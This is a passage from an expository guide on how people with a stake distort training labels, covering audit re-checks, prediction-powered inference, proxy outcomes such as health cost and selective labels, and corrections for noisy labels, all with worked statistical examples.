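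The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than properly sampling and documenting a very low one. A model trained on the auditors' figures would therefore overestimate pollution at the cleanest plants as well as underestimate it at the dirtiest. The original numbers are worth storing because labels of only "compliant" or "not compliant" don't show the clustering just under the limit.

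### Credit ratings and fraud labels

Credit ratings grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Some rating agencies are paid by the borrowers they rate, while others sell their ratings to investors. Strobl and Xia, in a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

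Different methods could explain a constant difference between the agencies, but it is harder for them to explain one that grows with the business at stake, although the companies that bring in the most business may also be larger and harder to judge. Investor-paid ratings aren't neutral either, because investors who own a bond may not want it downgraded, while those who hope to buy it cheaply may.

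The stake can also differ within one agency. Griffin and Tang, in another 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, looked at ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of debts). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. A provenance record that gave only the agency's name would not show this difference between teams.

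Researchers often take labels for corporate fraud from enforcement actions, so a company counts as fraudulent only if somebody caught it. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud this leaves out by treating the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen as a forced re-check of its former clients. Those companies came under extra scrutiny because their auditor had collapsed, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

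If Andersen's clients had committed fraud about as often as other companies, comparing how often fraud was found in each group shows how much normal scrutiny misses. For example, if investigators found fraud at 3% of other companies and 9% of former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of all fraud, and less if the extra scrutiny also missed some. Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about one-third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their estimate of the share detected ranges from 29% for fraud that auditors detected to 52% for the US securities regulator's enforcement releases, depending on how fraud is defined. The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than comparable companies is debatable, given why the firm collapsed.

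With those figures, 100 of every 1,000 large companies would be committing fraud, but only about 33 would have a positive label. A model that correctly flagged one of the other 67 would be penalized for a false positive. If investigators mostly look at certain kinds of company, the model will also learn to predict which companies get investigated. Better labels for the companies already in enforcement files would not help with either problem.

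### How large a penalty has to be

Checks can discourage false labels as well as reveal them. The earlier condition for when a false label pays can be turned round to find the necessary penalty. If p is now the chance of a check, F the penalty and s the stake, including any work saved, telling the truth pays when

p × F > s

With a 20% chance of a check, the penalty must exceed five times the stake. For a false diagnosis worth $300, that means more than $1,500. If a check exposes only 80% of false labels, the chance of being caught falls to 16% and the penalty must exceed $1,875.

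The four changes in Gujarat affected different terms in the formula. Random assignment and central pay lowered s, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor over a bad report. The re-checks raised p. Pay for accuracy raised F. The higher fee may have raised F too, because it gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital procurement in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This fits the formula, in which a large F has almost no effect if p is close to zero.

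The accuracy bonus was probably too small to work alone. A proper audit cost the auditor roughly 26,000 rupees more than one with no measurements, while falling from the most accurate half of auditors to the least accurate quarter cost 17,500 rupees. Reports from treated plants also began showing more pollution in the first season, before there was any stated penalty for inaccuracy. Auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme or their certification.

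A single large penalty has a weakness, because an author who will lose their licence the first time somebody catches them risks nothing more by lying again. Suppose an author writes ten false labels, each with a separate 20% chance of a check. The chance that at least one check exposes them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

The ten false labels are unprofitable only if the licence is worth more than 10s / 0.89, or about 11 times the stake in one label. Penalties that grow with the number of false labels avoid this problem.

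A penalty may make authors with an unconscious bias more careful, but it can't stop them from making errors they don't notice. Too harsh a penalty may also push honest authors towards whichever answer they think the checker will give.

### What 400 checks reveal

The half of the invented data set whose authors earn more for a positive label has 5,000 records, of which 20% are truly positive. The developer draws 400 of these at random and has somebody without a stake measure them again. On average, the sample will contain 80 truly positive cases and 320 truly negative ones.

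| | Label positive | Label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Truly negative | 48 | 272 | 320 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The 48 false positives among 320 true negatives give a false positive rate of 15%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a rate r estimated from n cases, it is √(r(1 − r)/n). Here that is

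√(0.15 × 0.85 / 320) = 2.0 percentage points

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 19%. That is enough to show that these authors have a higher false positive rate than the 5% in the other half. Sensitivity is less certain, with a standard error of 3.4 points, because the sample contains only 80 truly positive cases.

The sample has to include negative labels, because a check that looks only for unsupported diagnoses, like Medicare's audit of private plans, would find the 48 false positives but not the 8 missed cases. As with the Texas troopers, the sample is also too small to judge individuals. If 20 authors wrote the labels, each would have about 16 truly negative cases in the sample, and the standard error for one author's false positive rate would be about 9 percentage points.

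Precision depends mainly on the number of checks, while deterrence depends on the share of labels checked. If the file had 500,000 records instead of 5,000, a random 400 would still give the false positive rate to within about 2 points, but hardly any author would fear a check. In the file of 5,000, 400 checks cover 8% of the labels, so to deter a false label the penalty would have to exceed 12.5 times the stake, or $3,750 for the $300 diagnosis. Checking 20%, as in Gujarat, would take 1,000 checks.

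### Adding the distorted labels back in

The checked sample also gives an estimate of 20% for the true rate, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 2.0 percentage points. That estimate doesn't use the other 4,600 labels. Those labels are distorted but still informative, because a truly positive case is six times as likely as a truly negative one to be labeled positive.

Prediction-powered inference uses the large set of unreliable answers and corrects it with the small set of reliable ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for predictions from machine-learning models, and they trace the version for averages to the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. The method needs no assumption about how the predictions came about, so a developer can put the authors' labels in their place:

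estimate = label rate in the unchecked records + (true rate in the sample − label rate in the sample)

In the example this is 30% + (20% − 30%) = 20%. The bracket measures how far the labels overstate the rate, and adding it removes the distortion. For the standard error one needs two variances. The variance of the labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The error, meaning the true value minus the label, is +1 for the 2% of cases that the authors miss, −1 for the 12% that are false positives and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error is then

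√(0.21 / 4,600 + 0.13 / 400) = 1.9 points

This is barely better than the sample alone, and with worse labels it would be *less* precise. If the false positive rate were 20% instead of 15%, the standard error would rise to 2.1 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the labels a weight λ:

estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (label rate in the unchecked records − label rate in the sample)

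Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the labels. A value in between is better, as an unlucky sample shows. Suppose the checkers find that 84 of the 400 sampled cases are truly positive (21%), while the authors had labeled 132 of the 400 positive (33%) and 30% of the unchecked records positive. The plain version gives 30% + 21% − 33% = 18%, which overcorrects. Part of the sample's surplus of positive labels came from extra false positives, so that part is weak evidence about the true rate. With λ at 0.53, the estimate is 21% − 0.53 × 3% = 19.4%.

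The figure of 0.53 comes from a formula for the best weight in Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. It depends on how closely the labels follow the truth, which one measures by their covariance. Here that is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12, and

λ = 0.12 / (0.21 × (1 + 400/4,600)) = 0.53

The standard error with this weight is

√(0.16/400 − (0.12² / 0.21) × 4,600 / (400 × 5,000)) = 1.6 points

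| Method | Standard error of the true rate | Checks needed for the same precision without the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checked sample alone | 2.0 points | 400 |
| Labels added plainly | 1.9 points | About 430 |
| Labels added with the best weight | 1.6 points | About 660 |

The distorted labels therefore improve the estimate about as much as 260 extra checks would. These figures treat the 5,000 records as a sample from a longer stream of similar cases. All three errors would be slightly smaller if the estimate covered only those 5,000. In practice, the developer also has to estimate λ from the data.

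Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that using the labels cuts the number of checks needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the labels and the truth. Here R² is 0.43. To reach a standard error of 1 point, the developer would need 1,600 checks without the labels and about 1,060 with them. The reduction is 34% instead of 43% because the rule is for cases where the unchecked records vastly outnumber the checked ones.

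The method corrects only the overall rate, so the 4,600 unchecked labels are as wrong as before. Using the checked sample to train a better model also requires modelling the label writers' errors.

### How checks fail

The arithmetic assumes that the checkers are right. If checkers with no stake detect 95% of positive cases but also label 5% of negative ones positive, they will report a true rate of 20% as 23%. This 3-point error is larger than the standard error, and checking more records won't reduce it.

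Checkers may have stakes of their own. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results might weaken over time if the engineering colleges began to collude with the auditors. Even without collusion, a checker who sees the original label may defer to it. If checkers accept a third of the false positives in the example, the measured false positive rate falls from 15% to about 10%. A developer can reduce this by hiding the label from the checker and having a second person measure part of the sample without seeing the first result.

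India's later reforms again raise the question of who checks the checker. Gujarat adopted random assignment and re-checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued national rules that also assign auditors at random but leave fees to separate guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another and does nothing about bias where the government owns the company. It suggests that regulators could instead review a random subset of audits. If an official overrules a label, the AI developer needs to record a new author for it, because the stake has changed.

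A check can also mislead if authors can guess which records it will cover. Suppose they take enough care over those records to cut their false positive rate to 5%. The label rate in the checked sample is then 22%, 2 points above the true rate of 20%, while the rest of the file stays at 30%. The plain correction subtracts those 2 points from 30% and gives 28%. The checkers' results alone still give the right rate, since the authors' care doesn't change who is ill. A developer can detect the problem by comparing the label rates in checked and unchecked records. Random sampling should rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points here, so a difference of 8 points would be a clear warning.

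*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a guide to the method, describes a related mistake with machine predictions. If researchers train a model on the same data they use to correct it, its errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals are too narrow. A developer who uses a model's output in place of the interested parties' labels should therefore keep the checked sample out of that model's training data.

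Some checks come too late. A factory's emissions may change in the ten days between an audit and a re-check, which adds noise but doesn't favour either side unless plants behave differently for the two visits. Ten days after a transient ischaemic attack, there may be nothing left to measure, and the reviewer has to rely on the author's notes. Delay also weakens deterrence. In Connecticut, many of the state troopers with the most serious discrepancies had retired before anybody investigated, so their employer could no longer penalise them.

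Even a random sample of records misses cases that were never reported. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, roughly a third of the plants submitted no audit. Some had closed or weren't eligible, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty control plants were avoiding the audit system. Their final pollution survey therefore covered plants whether or not they had filed a report. A developer can do something similar by drawing the sample from a list that the people writing the accounts don't control, such as a register of factories, a hospital's admissions or a log of emergency calls. This works only for events that left some record.

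## Choosing the outcome to train on and to test against

A developer who knows that labels are distorted can repair them or train on an outcome their writers don't control. To repair them, the developer estimates how often the writers err, and in which kinds of cases, then adjusts for those errors. This keeps a label on every record, but the repair is only as good as the error estimate. Replacing the labels avoids that estimate but changes what the model predicts. For example, a model trained on deaths from heart disease predicts those deaths rather than diagnosing the disease. Sometimes no replacement exists, since some labels, such as whether a forum post is abusive, can't be checked by a laboratory test.

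Keeping distorted labels for the sake of more data can backfire. Ceccon and colleagues found that even when the bias in a disadvantaged group's labels was fairly weak, leaving the group out of the training data could serve its members better than including it.

### What makes a good replacement

An outcome that replaces the author's label should be close to the true state, unaffected by the author's stake, and recorded for nearly every case. Few outcomes do well on all three criteria.

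| Outcome, and the label it would replace | Closeness to the true state | Freedom from the author's stake | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar, for "has diabetes" | Close | A machine produces the number, but the doctor decides whom to test | Only people who had the test |
| Death, for "seriously ill" | Loose, since many ill people survive | The death is hard to distort, but a doctor writes down its cause | Nearly everyone, after a long wait |
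| A later correction of the accounts, for "the accounts have a serious problem" | Close when it happens | Good if someone other than the auditor forces it | Misses problems that nobody discovers |
| Body-camera video, for "the person resisted" | Close for whatever the camera can see | The officer decides when to switch it on | Only filmed encounters |
| Cost of care, for "needs care" | Loose | The hospital earns money from it | Every insured patient, but only for care they received |

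*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a more exact criterion for bias between groups of people. It covers proxy outcomes, which are recorded quantities used in place of the thing one wants to predict, when they are consequences of the true state. Such a proxy is unbiased if, among people in the same true state, it doesn't depend on their group. The same criterion works for stakes. Among equally ill patients, a blood test should give the same readings whoever is paying, whereas diagnosis codes vary with the payer. Stakes can also begin to affect an outcome that was previously free of them. If insurers started paying clinics according to patients' blood sugar, clinics would have a reason to measure it at times that give favorable readings.

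### Health cost in place of health need

The best-known example of a badly chosen outcome comes from software that US hospitals use to pick patients for extra help from nurses and doctors. The software predicted each patient's future cost of care, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the software's scores for about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically picked out everyone above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

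The software didn't use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination kept Black patients from getting as much care. A model that predicted cost correctly therefore had to underestimate their need.

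The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the outcome.

| Outcome used in training | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
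| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, and that group also accounted for more of the illness. The larger, often-quoted rise from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was meant to predict, so no retrained model achieved this result.

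The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training on a mixture of health and cost, with the same inputs and method, reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758.

The new outcome, the count of chronic conditions, has its own weakness because it depends on diagnosis codes. People who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the count may still understate Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared measurements from patients with the same score, and found that Black patients had higher blood pressure and worse-controlled blood sugar than White patients. This supports their finding, but the training label still depends on the codes. In a private Medicare plan, a model trained to predict the number of conditions would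 partly learn coding intensity.

Developers may be able to compare candidate outcomes before they train a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that uses a sample of 1,024 patients to choose the least biased of the same three outcomes.

### Diagnosis codes compared with laboratory tests

Laboratory results, an obvious replacement for diagnosis codes, can pick out very different patients. *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning* (Whitlock, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in All of Us, a US research programme that collects volunteers' health data. For valley fever, a fungal infection found mainly in Arizona and California, 811 patients had the code and 619 had a positive blood test, but only 24 had both. For heart attacks, 14,875 patients had the code and 23,598 had a high level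 of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but only 6,531 had both.

The choice also affected who counted as ill. Hispanic people made up 23% of the patients with a valley fever code and 50% of those with a positive test. Women made up 42% of the patients with a heart attack code and 56% of those with high troponin.

Whitlock and colleagues offer two explanations, both related to billing. Doctors may enter a code when they order a test and leave it there after the result comes back negative, and they may omit the code for a disease when they are billing for something else.

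The tests may have been wrong, though. Troponin also rises in kidney failure and severe infections, and a patient with a code but no positive result may have been tested at another hospital. The laboratory data also seem to mix units. The paper reports a median albumin (a blood protein) of 36 or 37 grams per decilitre for heart attack patients, roughly ten times the normal level. If hospitals also reported troponin in different units, some of the 23,598 patients may have had normal results. Requiring both a code and a positive test would be safer, but it would leave only 24 people with valley fever, far too few to train on.

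### Outcomes that exist only for selected cases

Some outcomes can be observed only if someone makes a particular decision. Police find out whether a person is carrying contraband only if they search, and a bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it lends. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed that a model trained on searches by biased officers can reverse their bias rather than inherit it.

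In their model, an officer sees things that the file doesn't record, such as how a person behaves, and searches if

estimated chance of contraband ≥ c − τ

As in Luh's model, c is the cost of a search. A biased officer has a τ above zero for Black people, which lowers the threshold for searching them. In all other cases, τ is zero.

Suppose there are 100 White and 100 Black people. In each group, 50 people act nervous and 40% of them carry contraband. The other 50 are calm and 10% of them carry it. The true carrying rate is therefore 25% in both groups. Officers search only the nervous White people but search every Black person, and the file doesn't record who was nervous.

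| What the model learns to predict | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 20 of 50 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Whether officers searched | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Contraband found, counting people not searched as clean | 20 of 100 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

A model trained only on the people officers searched, to predict who had contraband, rates White people as the greater risk, which reverses the officers' bias. A model trained to predict whom officers searched reproduces their bias, and so does one that counts everyone they didn't search as having no contraband.

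The reversal doesn't make the model accurate, since 40% is much too high for White people. The reversal also depends on nervousness being missing from the file. If it were recorded, the model would predict contraband on 40% of nervous people in both groups. Rambachan and Roth checked the result on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme by deleting searches to create different degrees of bias, and the predictions changed as expected from the theory. Because they created the bias themselves, the simulation doesn't show how New York's officers behaved.

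The result also depends on officers recording their finds honestly. If they ignore half of the contraband they find on White people, the White rate drops to 10 of 50, or 20%, and the model again rates Black people as the greater risk. Recording race falsely can have the same effect. Suppose officers list 20 failed searches of Black people as searches of White people, as some Texas troopers may have done with Hispanic drivers. The rates become 25 of 80 (31%) for Black people and 20 of 70 (29%) for White people. Switching from the decision to the finding therefore helps only if the officers' stake does not affect how they record the finding.

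Even with honest records, we can't calculate the true rate for White people from the data. Twenty of the 100 had contraband, and anywhere from none to all of the 50 who weren't searched could have had it, so the rate is between 20% and 70%. Narrowing that range takes outside information, as it does for the missing stops that Knox and colleagues studied.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that decisions can also change the outcome itself. Suppose a disease kills 30% of patients without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat everyone who looks seriously ill. A model trained on deaths learns that these patients have a 10% risk. If the hospital stopped treating them because of that, three times as many would die. Few outcomes are less affected by the author's stake than death, but it is misleading here unless the developer also knows who received treatment.

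### When to leave out a feature

If the developer has to keep a distorted outcome, changing the model's inputs may still help. Developers usually give a model every available feature, on the assumption that it will ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that an extra feature can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the true outcome worse. If the model's prediction is linear in the feature, leaving it out is guaranteed to do no harm when

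sign of Cov(feature, proxy | other features) = −sign of Cov(feature, truth | other features)

A feature should be dropped if, among cases that are alike in every other feature, higher values of it go with a higher proxy but a lower true outcome, or the reverse.

Suppose two people have four past arrests each. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and for one in five in the second's. The first person has therefore committed about 8 offences and the second about 20. Suppose also that each person's number of offences moves halfway towards an average of 10 in the next period.

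Heavily policed area: 9 offences, 4.5 arrests

Lightly policed area: 15 offences, 3 arrests

Of two people with equal past arrests, a model given their neighbourhoods correctly predicts more arrests for the one in the more heavily policed area. If a judge reads the scores as risks of offending, they rank the two people in the wrong order. A model without the neighbourhood gives them the same score, which is less wrong. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analysed a similar case in which neighbourhood had no effect on offending. Among people with equal past arrests, their formulas give a covariance of +0.31 between policing and future arrests, and of −0.064 between policing and future offending. If heavily policed areas have much more offending, the second figure becomes positive and the rule of leaving out the neighbourhood no longer applies.

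A patient's insurer could be a feature of this kind. Among patients with the same number of recorded diagnoses, those whose insurer pursues diagnoses aggressively are probably healthier but will probably receive more diagnoses next year.

The file shows only how the feature relates to the proxy. Its relation to the truth has to be assumed or estimated from a checked sample, and the researchers recommend measuring the truth for a subset of cases where possible. They had such a measure in a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features, and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past costs. The second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme.

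Removing a field from the training data doesn't always remove the information, because a model may be able to infer it from the rest. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) added an artificial advantage for men to the scores of 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They then turned the application documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and left out the gender field. Given a random man and a random woman, a model using the embeddings could still identify which was which 99.6% of the time. The researchers then had a language model score each application on criteria that experts had chosen, such as coursework and work experience. Models trained on these criterion scores in place of the embeddings selected better applicants, with smaller gaps between men and women. However, the artificial bias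 depended only on gender. If admissions staff had overvalued famous employers, a criterion for work experience could have passed that bias on.

### Modelling how the proxy arises

A developer can also keep the proxy and describe how the true state produces it. Guerdan and colleagues do this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. The true state has an arrow to the recorded proxy, and a decision such as treatment may have arrows to both. To draw the diagram, the developer has to list what else affects the record. An arrow from insurance to diagnosis, for example, means that equally ill people have different chances of being diagnosed depending on their insurance.

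A measurement model puts numbers on these arrows. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, used one to predict diabetes from diagnoses. They cite an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes have no diagnosis, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had a diagnosis, and every diagnosis were correct, the true rates would be

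insured: 10% / 0.84 = 11.9%

uninsured: 10% / 0.71 = 14.1%

Their model makes this adjustment person by person. It assigns everyone an unobserved level of severity, and anyone above zero has diabetes. A diagnosis requires a higher level, and people without insurance need a higher level still. The researchers tested the model on a national survey that had also measured blood sugar. It predicted diabetes better than ordinary models did, whether or not those used insurance status. Including insurance status made the ordinary model worse, the same problem Zanger-Tishler and colleagues described.

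Mikhaeil and colleagues stress that the thresholds can't be worked out from the diagnoses and must come from outside knowledge. If only 20% of uninsured people with diabetes lacked a diagnosis, the true rate of diabetes among uninsured people in the example would be 12.5% instead of 14.1%. The model also assumes that nobody receives a false diagnosis. That may be reasonable for answers to a health survey, but not for records in which an extra diagnosis brings in money.

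### Testing when the test labels are distorted too

A developer who chooses a good training outcome can still pick the wrong model by testing against the old labels. The hospital software would have passed an ordinary test, because its cost predictions were accurate. In the invented data set, a model that is always right agrees with only 86% of the labels from authors who earn more for a positive label, while a model that imitates those authors can agree with nearly 100%.

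How closely a model can imitate the authors depends on how predictable their errors are. If the errors fell at random, no model could anticipate them, and a model that was always right would score highest. A model that anticipated all the false positives but none of the missed cases would score 98%.

**Scores by author group.** Suppose both halves of the data set contain similar cases, and the authors without a stake make errors only on cases that the authors with a stake also get wrong.

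| Scored against | Model that is always right | Perfect imitator of the authors with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from authors who earn more for a positive | 86% | 100% |
| Labels from authors who earn the same either way | 94% | 92% |
| All 10,000 labels | 90% | 96% |
| The true state | 100% | 86% |

The combined score is higher for the imitator than for the accurate model. Scoring the two groups' labels separately reveals the imitator, because it does worse on the labels from authors without a stake, while the accurate model does better on them. Like any comparison of authors, this works only if the groups had similar cases.

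The most direct test is to score the models on a checked sample that the developer kept out of training. With 400 checks, the imitator's score of 86% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the developer could easily tell it from a perfect model. Real candidates are usually closer in accuracy. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of cases and the better one is right in 60% of those, making it 2 points more accurate overall. A random 400 cases would contain only about 40 disagreements, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 1.6 points. Checking 400 disagreements instead would cut that standard error to 0.5 points, because cases where the models agree can't show which is better. But those 400 cases wouldn't give either model's overall accuracy.

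**Outcomes that arrive later.** Suppose that 30% of patients who have a condition go to hospital with it within three years, and 2% of other patients do. Among the 5,000 patients whose labels were written by people with a stake, the imitator flags 600 whom the accurate model doesn't, and about 12 of them will go to hospital. The accurate model flags 100 whom the imitator misses, and about 30 of them will. The difference between 2% and 30% is clear even though most patients with the condition don't go to hospital in that time. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly compared scores based on one year's insurance claims with the next year's blood pressure and laboratory results.

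This test fails if the original label changes what happens next, for example because patients with a positive label receive treatment that keeps them out of hospital. It also fails if the hospital has the same reason to record the condition as the person who wrote the original label.

**Changes in the payment rule.** A developer can train a model on records from before a change and test it on records from afterwards. If the extra payment ends and the label writers' false positive rate falls from 15% to 5%, the accurate model's agreement with the labels rises from 86% to 94%, while the imitator's falls from 100% to 92%. A fall alone is weak evidence of imitation, since models often do worse on newer records for other reasons. The evidence is stronger if the model's scores hold steady for a condition whose payment didn't change.

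If the rule hasn't changed, the developer can test the model by editing the records. Isley and colleagues used language models to swap names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the applications, then compared the predictions for the male and female versions. A developer could similarly change only the insurer on a patient's record. If the predicted chance of disease jumps, the model is using the insurer, but if it stays the same, the model may still be inferring the insurer from the wording of the notes.

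## Modelling the author's effect on the label

Sometimes no better outcome exists, and a developer has to train on the distorted labels. The developer can then model the author as a second cause of the label, alongside the true state. In the simplest version, each group of authors has its own sensitivity and false positive rate. In the invented data set of 10,000 records, a positive label is right 60% of the time if its author earns more for a positive, and 82% of the time otherwise. Roughly 3% of negative labels are wrong in each half of the data. The developer should therefore discount positives from authors who earn more for them, but has little reason to discount those authors' negatives.

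### Undoing known error rates

If a checked sample has supplied a group's error rates, the true rate follows from the reported one:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is (30% − 15%) / (90% − 15%) = 20% for the authors with a stake and (22% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 20% for the others.

The formula also works on a model's output for a single case. Suppose a model trained on the first group's labels gives a patient a 45% chance of a positive label. The patient's chance of having the condition is then (45% − 15%) / 75% = 40%. An output below 15% would give a negative probability, which is a sign that the error rates are wrong or vary between kinds of patient.

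Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, put the correction into the training loss instead. Let L₁ be the loss if the case counts as positive and L₀ the loss if it counts as negative. Let m be the share of true positives that the authors miss, and w their false positive rate. The corrected losses are

positive label: ((1 − w) × L₁ − m × L₀) / (1 − m − w)

negative label: ((1 − m) × L₀ − w × L₁) / (1 − m − w)

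With m = 0.10 and w = 0.15, a positive label contributes 1.133 L₁ − 0.133 L₀ and a negative one 1.2 L₀ − 0.2 L₁. These weights look odd, but they work on average. Authors label 90% of truly positive cases positive and 10% negative, so the average loss on such a case is

0.9 × (1.133 L₁ − 0.133 L₀) + 0.1 × (1.2 L₀ − 0.2 L₁) = L₁

which is what a correct label would have given. Labels from the authors without a stake get milder weights, 1.118 and −0.118 for a positive.

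The subtraction causes problems in practice because L₀ grows without limit as a model becomes certain that a case is positive. A model flexible enough to memorise individual labels can therefore lower the corrected loss indefinitely. The division also magnifies noise. If authors correctly labelled 60% of true positives and mislabelled 40% of true negatives, a positive label would contribute 3 L₁ − 2 L₀, and the developer would need far more data.

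Both corrections also assume one false positive rate for all of a group's negative cases, which is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 truly negative cases are borderline, and authors with a stake label 45% of those positive but only 5% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is still 15%. But among healthy borderline patients, the formula turns the reported 45% into an estimated true rate of 40%, when it should be zero. Fixing this requires separate error rates for borderline cases and a larger checked sample to estimate them.

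### Estimating error rates from overlapping labels

When several authors have labelled the same cases, a method by Dawid and Skene (1979), from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, can estimate their error rates without a checked sample. It runs in a loop:

1. Take the majority label for each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each author's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that author's sensitivity and false positive rate, and estimate the true rate from the same answers.
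3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the true rate is 20% and authors A, B and C each have a sensitivity of 90%. A has a false positive rate of 5%, B and C of 15%. On one case A writes "no" while B and C write "yes". Step 3 multiplies the probabilities of these labels under each possible true state:

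positive: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162

negative: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0171

The chance that the case is positive is 0.0162 / (0.0162 + 0.0171), or 49%, although a majority vote would have settled on "yes".

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if authors err independently, given the true state. If B and C work under the same payment rule and always make the same mistakes, C's label adds no information to B's. Without C's label, the products become 0.018 and 0.114, and the chance drops to 14%.

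The method can't detect this from the labels. Take 1,000 cases, of which 200 are truly positive. B and C always agree, so they form the majority every time, and step 2 gives them an error rate of zero. A agrees with only 168 of their 300 positive labels, so the method estimates A's sensitivity at 56%, even though A is the most accurate of the three. Step 3 then reproduces the provisional answers, and the loop stops with an estimated positive rate of 30% instead of the actual 20%. A million cases would give the same result. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the underlying problem, which is that models of this family define a reliable annotator as one who agrees with the consensus.

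A developer who knows from the provenance record that B and C share a payment rule can count them as one author, but that leaves two authors, which is too few. With two authors, the method has five unknowns (the true rate and two error rates for each author), but the frequencies of the four possible label combinations give only three independent numbers. Three authors give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if the authors really are independent.

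### Deleting suspicious labels

Most files have only one label per case, so there are no overlapping labels to compare. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method for finding labels that are probably wrong by comparing them with a model's predictions. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky's *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) adapts it for groups whose labels contain different kinds of error. This version trains a separate model for each group and collects its predictions on records it didn't train on. It then averages those predictions separately for the group's positive and negative labels. It removes a positive label if its prediction is below the average for negatives, and a negative label if its prediction is above the average for positives.

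If the averages were 65% for positive labels and 15% for negative ones, the method would delete a positive label with a prediction of 8% and keep one with a prediction of 40%.

Li and colleagues first tried this on an invented population of 10,000, in which 40% of the minority group's true positives were labelled negative and 20% of the majority group's true negatives were labelled positive. The separate models found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, and the improvement was greater in the minority group. Ordinary confident learning fits one model to everyone, and that model mostly learned the majority's pattern. After its deletions, the minority's remaining labels missed more true positives than after random deletion.

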